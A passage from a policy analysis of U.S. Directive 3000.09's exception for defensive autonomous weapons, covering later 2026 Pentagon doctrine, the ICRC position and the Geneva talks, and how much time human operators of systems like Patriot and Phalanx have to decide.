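| Risk more mistaken shots in order to miss fewer missiles | A heavy attack is under way | Until the attack ends |
| Fire anywhere in a given arc | No friendly ship or aircraft is in it | Minutes |

The balance of risks that Santoro wants policymakers to fix in advance therefore needs to change during a war, sometimes within an hour. A setting that makes sense when most tracks are missiles will kill civilians once the raid is over and airliners return.

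Bode and Watts raise the same concern in a footnote that credits the lawyer Maya Brehm. They note that the surroundings may change while an automatic system is running, and that it may engage several targets before a person next intervenes. Designers could limit both risks by making the system return to semi-automatic mode after a set time or number of shots unless the crew renews the authorisation, and by blocking fire towards a friendly ship whose reported position is out of date. If the authorisation lapsed during a raid, the result could be fatal, so the system would have to warn the crew in time to renew it.

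During an hour-long raid, a nine-minute limit would require six renewals. Each would add judgement only if the crew looked at what had changed, such as new flights or the position of nearby ships. If they renewed by reflex, they would be rubber-stamping the firing mode, as a C-RAM operator may rubber-stamp a shot. Next to a busy airfield, where a check might stay valid for two minutes, a crew under attack may be unable to keep up. The captain could then move the ship, require approval for each shot at anything that might be an aircraft, or ask the authorities to stop civilian flights.

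## Rules for defensive weapons that fire automatically

United States policy on weapons that can fire without a person's approval treats many defensive weapons more leniently than other weapons. The policy is set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, writes in *Noteworthy* that the 2023 version was the first major update.

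The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and much of the rest concerns who has to approve a weapon before troops can use it. It does not require a person in the loop. It also does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, as Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, pointed out in War on the Rocks in 2025.

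The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon with an automatic mode therefore counts as autonomous even if its crew normally keeps it in semi-automatic mode. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, does not need this review.

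The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets at once, but it must be a particular group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a type of aircraft. An operator who approves the interception of ten missiles already on the radar has probably selected targets, but a captain who switches on a gun before a raid has only chosen a type. This partly settles how to count attacks, which Article 36's 2013 paper left open, although here the answer determines only which weapons need a review.

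### The exception for defensive weapons

Some autonomous weapons can skip the senior review because they defend people against attacks that leave little time. To qualify, a weapon has to meet all of these conditions:

1. An operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions.
2. The weapon selects and engages materiel, the military's word for equipment, and not people.
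3. It provides local defence.
4. It intercepts attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks".
5. It defends an installation with personnel, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board.

The directive does not define "local" or "time-critical". "Materiel" ordinarily includes ships and aircraft, so a weapon can qualify even if it fires at aircraft with people inside.

The exception in the older version of the Department of Defense's directive covered only the defence of manned installations, and of manned platforms by weapons on board. The 2023 version added "networked defense", which allows the weapon to be away from what it defends, as when one ship defends another. It also added a separate exception for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This exception is harder to justify, because a mistaken shot could still kill people when the weapon is only protecting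 a machine. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, but defines an operator as a person.

The next table shows how the conditions would probably apply to three weapons from earlier sections if the Pentagon proposed each of them today with an automatic mode.

| Condition | Ship's gun against missiles | Patriot battery | Orbital interceptor |
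|---|---|---|---|
| Operator can stop it in time | Yes, if the line of fire is clear | On paper, by aborting the missile in flight | Possibly, during the interceptor's flight |
| Targets are materiel | Yes | Yes, including crewed aircraft | Yes |
| Defence is local | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| Attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | Yes | Yes for ballistic missiles, less clearly for one aircraft | Yes |
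| Defends an installation or platform with people | Yes | Yes for a base, unclear for a city or troops in the field | Unclear for a whole country |

The ship's gun best fits the directive's definition of supervision, although it fires so quickly that its override is weak. The extra rounds it fires before an operator can stop it do no unacceptable damage over empty sea, but in 1991 the battleship Missouri was in the line of fire. The directive defines supervision by the weapon's design, but the damage an operator can prevent also depends on where the gun is pointing.

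A crew using the same gun against a lone speedboat has time to look at the boat before firing, so the attack is hard to call time-critical. Commanders must get specific approval before they use a weapon outside the exceptions, so a captain who left the gun in automatic mode against such boats might need a senior review that using it against missiles would not require.

Patriot shows that a weapon can meet a design condition and still escape human control in practice. Its crews can abort an interceptor in flight, but in April 2003 they had too little time to do so and save Nathan White. The exception also depends on the weapon's intended purpose, so a battery meant to stop ballistic missiles qualifies even if its computer misidentifies a friendly jet as one.

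An orbital interceptor may meet the supervision condition more easily than the requirement that the defence be local. Engineers could let an operator call off the shot in flight, but the defence is much harder to describe as local when the interceptor hits a missile over China to protect a city in North America. The networked-defence clause allows the weapon to be at a distance from the place it defends, but the defence must still be local.

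The directive also contains a flow chart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs a review, but the chart leaves out the word "local". An official who relied on it alone might exempt the orbital interceptor. The policy text is the better guide because the chart is only an aid. Under that text, an interceptor with an automatic mode would probably need the review.

A review might not stop or even slow the weapon, because the officials could approve it or the deputy secretary of defense could waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

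### What an exempt weapon still has to satisfy

A weapon that is exempt from the review must still meet the directive's other requirements. Engineers must test it under realistic conditions, lawyers must review it, and its controls must show operators what the system is doing. The military must also train the operators. The weapon must keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get new instructions. Officials must record why they consider the weapon exempt.

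Under these requirements, clear information about the system's status might have reminded the Patriot director in 2003 that the batteries were in automatic mode, and realistic tests might have exposed the false tracks. The directive came later, so those cases cannot show whether it works. However, exempt weapons miss one explicit check, because only the senior reviewers have to verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets".

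The general rules require designers to reduce unintended engagements, and the laws of war protect civilians in any case. The missing check matters little for a gun firing over open sea, but it would have mattered a great deal for Patriot in Iraq, where friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

Outsiders can hardly judge how strict the reviews are. Kathleen Hicks, who approved the 2023 text, said the United States had been using autonomous systems "for decades", and gave Aegis destroyers and Phalanx as examples. But DefenseScoop could not get the Pentagon to disclose whether any weapon had gone through a senior review (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

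The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so software that cuts a laptop off from a network, or might one day strike back at an attacker, needs no approval under it. It excludes systems that are not weapons too, which leaves unclear whether it covers software that sorts tracks and passes recommendations to a launcher. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would close a gap for tools like the one the Pentagon sought in September 2026, whose alerts could go either to an operator or to an automated process.

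### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved without announcement a new version of its targeting doctrine, the procedures by which American forces choose what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the document in a report republished by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used here, people would move from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

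The argument that weapons must fire automatically because people decide too slowly is usually weaker for attack than for defence, since an attacker can often choose when to strike. Some targets do disappear quickly, such as a mobile launcher that drives off after firing, but a planner who makes this argument should have to show that the target would disappear before a person could decide.

The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the laws of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

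When asked about the changes, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is not true of all American weapons, because a Phalanx in automatic mode selects and fires at targets by itself. The official may have meant only newer AI and not a gun that applies fixed rules, or may not have counted a shot at an incoming missile as a critical operational decision. The statement could be true in either case, but it would then not cover automatic defences. It also seems at odds with Emil Michael's argument three months earlier that people could not react in time to a Chinese missile.

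### The promised revision of the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The update is supposed to keep pace with AI while respecting the chain of command. The memorandum contains nothing specific about defensive weapons. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed", but sets no limit on how long the correction may take.

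A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a rapid rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited how far commanders and operators could exercise judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee had drafted a defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A law would be harder for a defence secretary to change than a directive, but the phrase would not specify how much judgement is appropriate when a missile is ten seconds away.

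The Pentagon does not appear to have published the revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have issued one privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version remains the public rule, and the public cannot tell whether or how the exception for defensive weapons has changed.

The ExecutiveGov article *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a department order of 28 September to approve counter-drone weapons faster. Under the order, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. The order does not change the rules for operating the weapons. It therefore speeds up decisions that take weeks or months, when people have the most time to find a fault.

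Hegseth also plans a new command for autonomous warfare, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission is to build and sustain uncrewed systems quickly and at scale. As the military deploys more of these systems, it will have more use for the exception for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

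There is some evidence that programmes do not always follow the Pentagon's existing guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small and included tools as well as weapons, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, monitoring after deployment is how a military would discover that a rule written for one battlefield had stopped working on another. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

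### The Red Cross position

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. It would ban those whose effects people cannot predict and those that directly target humans, Anews reports. In its 2021 position, the ICRC suggested that other autonomous weapons should fire only at objects that are military by nature, and only in places without civilians. States should also limit how long these weapons operate, over what area and on what scale. A person should supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

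Most existing missile defences would probably fall under the restrictions. A Phalanx that fires at sea-skimming missiles meets the restrictions fairly easily, since a missile is a military object and the gun covers a small area. Iron Dome protects towns from rockets, so a strict rule against operating near civilians would prohibit a weapon meant to save them. The treaty would need to distinguish civilians the weapon endangers from those it defends.

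Patriot is a harder case. A fighter is a military object, so firing at one might not count as targeting humans, even though the shot may kill the crew. The American exception makes the same distinction with the word "materiel". Predictability is a bigger problem, because the crews of 2003 did not expect their computer to classify a landing Tornado as a missile. If a weapon counts as unpredictable regardless of setting, a ban might cover Patriot's automatic mode entirely. If predictability depends on the setting, the same mode could be lawful against a missile raid in closed airspace and unlawful beside a busy route for returning aircraft. The second reading fits the evidence better but is harder to verify, because inspectors can examine a launcher more easily than an air traffic plan.

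An orbital interceptor would test most of the restrictions because it would operate for years, cover much of the planet and drop debris on countries outside the conflict. A rule that limits duration and area would have to apply only while operators have automatic fire enabled. Otherwise, no such system could comply.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement. At the treaty's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol to the treaty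 or something weaker.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban and that the United States was among those that opposed that mandate. The UN Secretary-General had hoped for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN resolution, approved in committee the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing.

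The agreement does not settle which weapons the instrument will cover, which matters a great deal for missile defence. Ziegler says the proposed ban would cover weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire. Taken literally, that includes Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode, which many governments operate and would be unlikely to give up. The ICRC's approach would let governments keep these weapons under conditions. A proposal closer to the American directive might exempt supervised defences from the strictest requirements.

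In a 2023 report that states adopted by consensus, the expert group already said that governments should, when necessary, limit what types of targets such weapons can engage and how long, where and at what scale they operate. Working drafts since then have used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Control" is a concession to supporters of meaningful human control, while "judgement" and "context-appropriate" resemble the American wording. The phrase could cover both a person who approves every shot and a captain who set the limits earlier, which are the two views of control that philosophers and lawyers dispute.

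Limits on how long a weapon can operate automatically would be more useful for missile defence than that phrase, because a captain could apply them without settling the dispute. But the 2023 wording gives no figures, so a government could set the limit at a month.

### The American and Chinese statements

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In its broader account, China said the two countries should always keep AI under human control.

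Even if Bessent's version is accurate, it would rule out little, because a commander who puts a battery in automatic mode is involved in what it does afterwards, and so is an operator who approves a shot without looking at it. The promise covers a wider range of decisions than the two countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear launches, but it is even less detailed, and without a text neither government can easily hold the other to it.

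### Which rules deal with decision time

None of these rules or statements sets a minimum time for a person to decide. The table compares what each would require.

| Rule or statement | Role of people | Provision on time |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise appropriate judgement; for exempt defences, be able to end an engagement | They must be able to act before damage becomes unacceptable; engagements must stay within the intended period |
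| Targeting doctrine of April 2026 | Monitor AI that initiates actions, in its account of future systems | None; it gives speed as a reason for more autonomy |
| Presidential memorandum of June 2026 | Be able to monitor and correct AI | None |
| Red Cross position | Supervise effectively and be able to switch the weapon off | Intervention must be timely; limits on how long the weapon operates |
| UN expert group's 2023 report | Receive suitable training and instructions | Limits on how long the weapon operates, when necessary |
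| Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks | Be involved in military decisions | None |

The directive and the Red Cross position come closest to addressing the problem, because both require that a person can intervene before it is too late. But a person with enough time to intervene may still not know whether they should, as the loss of the Tornado showed.

Unlike the other proposals, Jacqueline Viteznik's specifies a delay of five seconds, but it would not apply to defences against incoming munitions. A fixed delay would suit these weapons badly because five seconds is too long for a gun facing a supersonic missile and too short for a Patriot crew that needs to ask headquarters about an unidentified aircraft.

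The Pentagon could instead define "time-critical" by whether crews have enough time to identify a target. Officials already have to record why a defensive weapon is exempt from senior review. For each type of target, they could also record how many seconds are available for a decision and how many seconds trained crews needed in realistic tests to identify the target correctly. Automatic mode would qualify for the exemption only where crews needed more time than they had. A ship's gun would qualify against a fast missile but not against a lone speedboat. Patriot might qualify against a salvo of ballistic missiles but not against a single descending aircraft, so its software would need to let crews choose a different mode for each.
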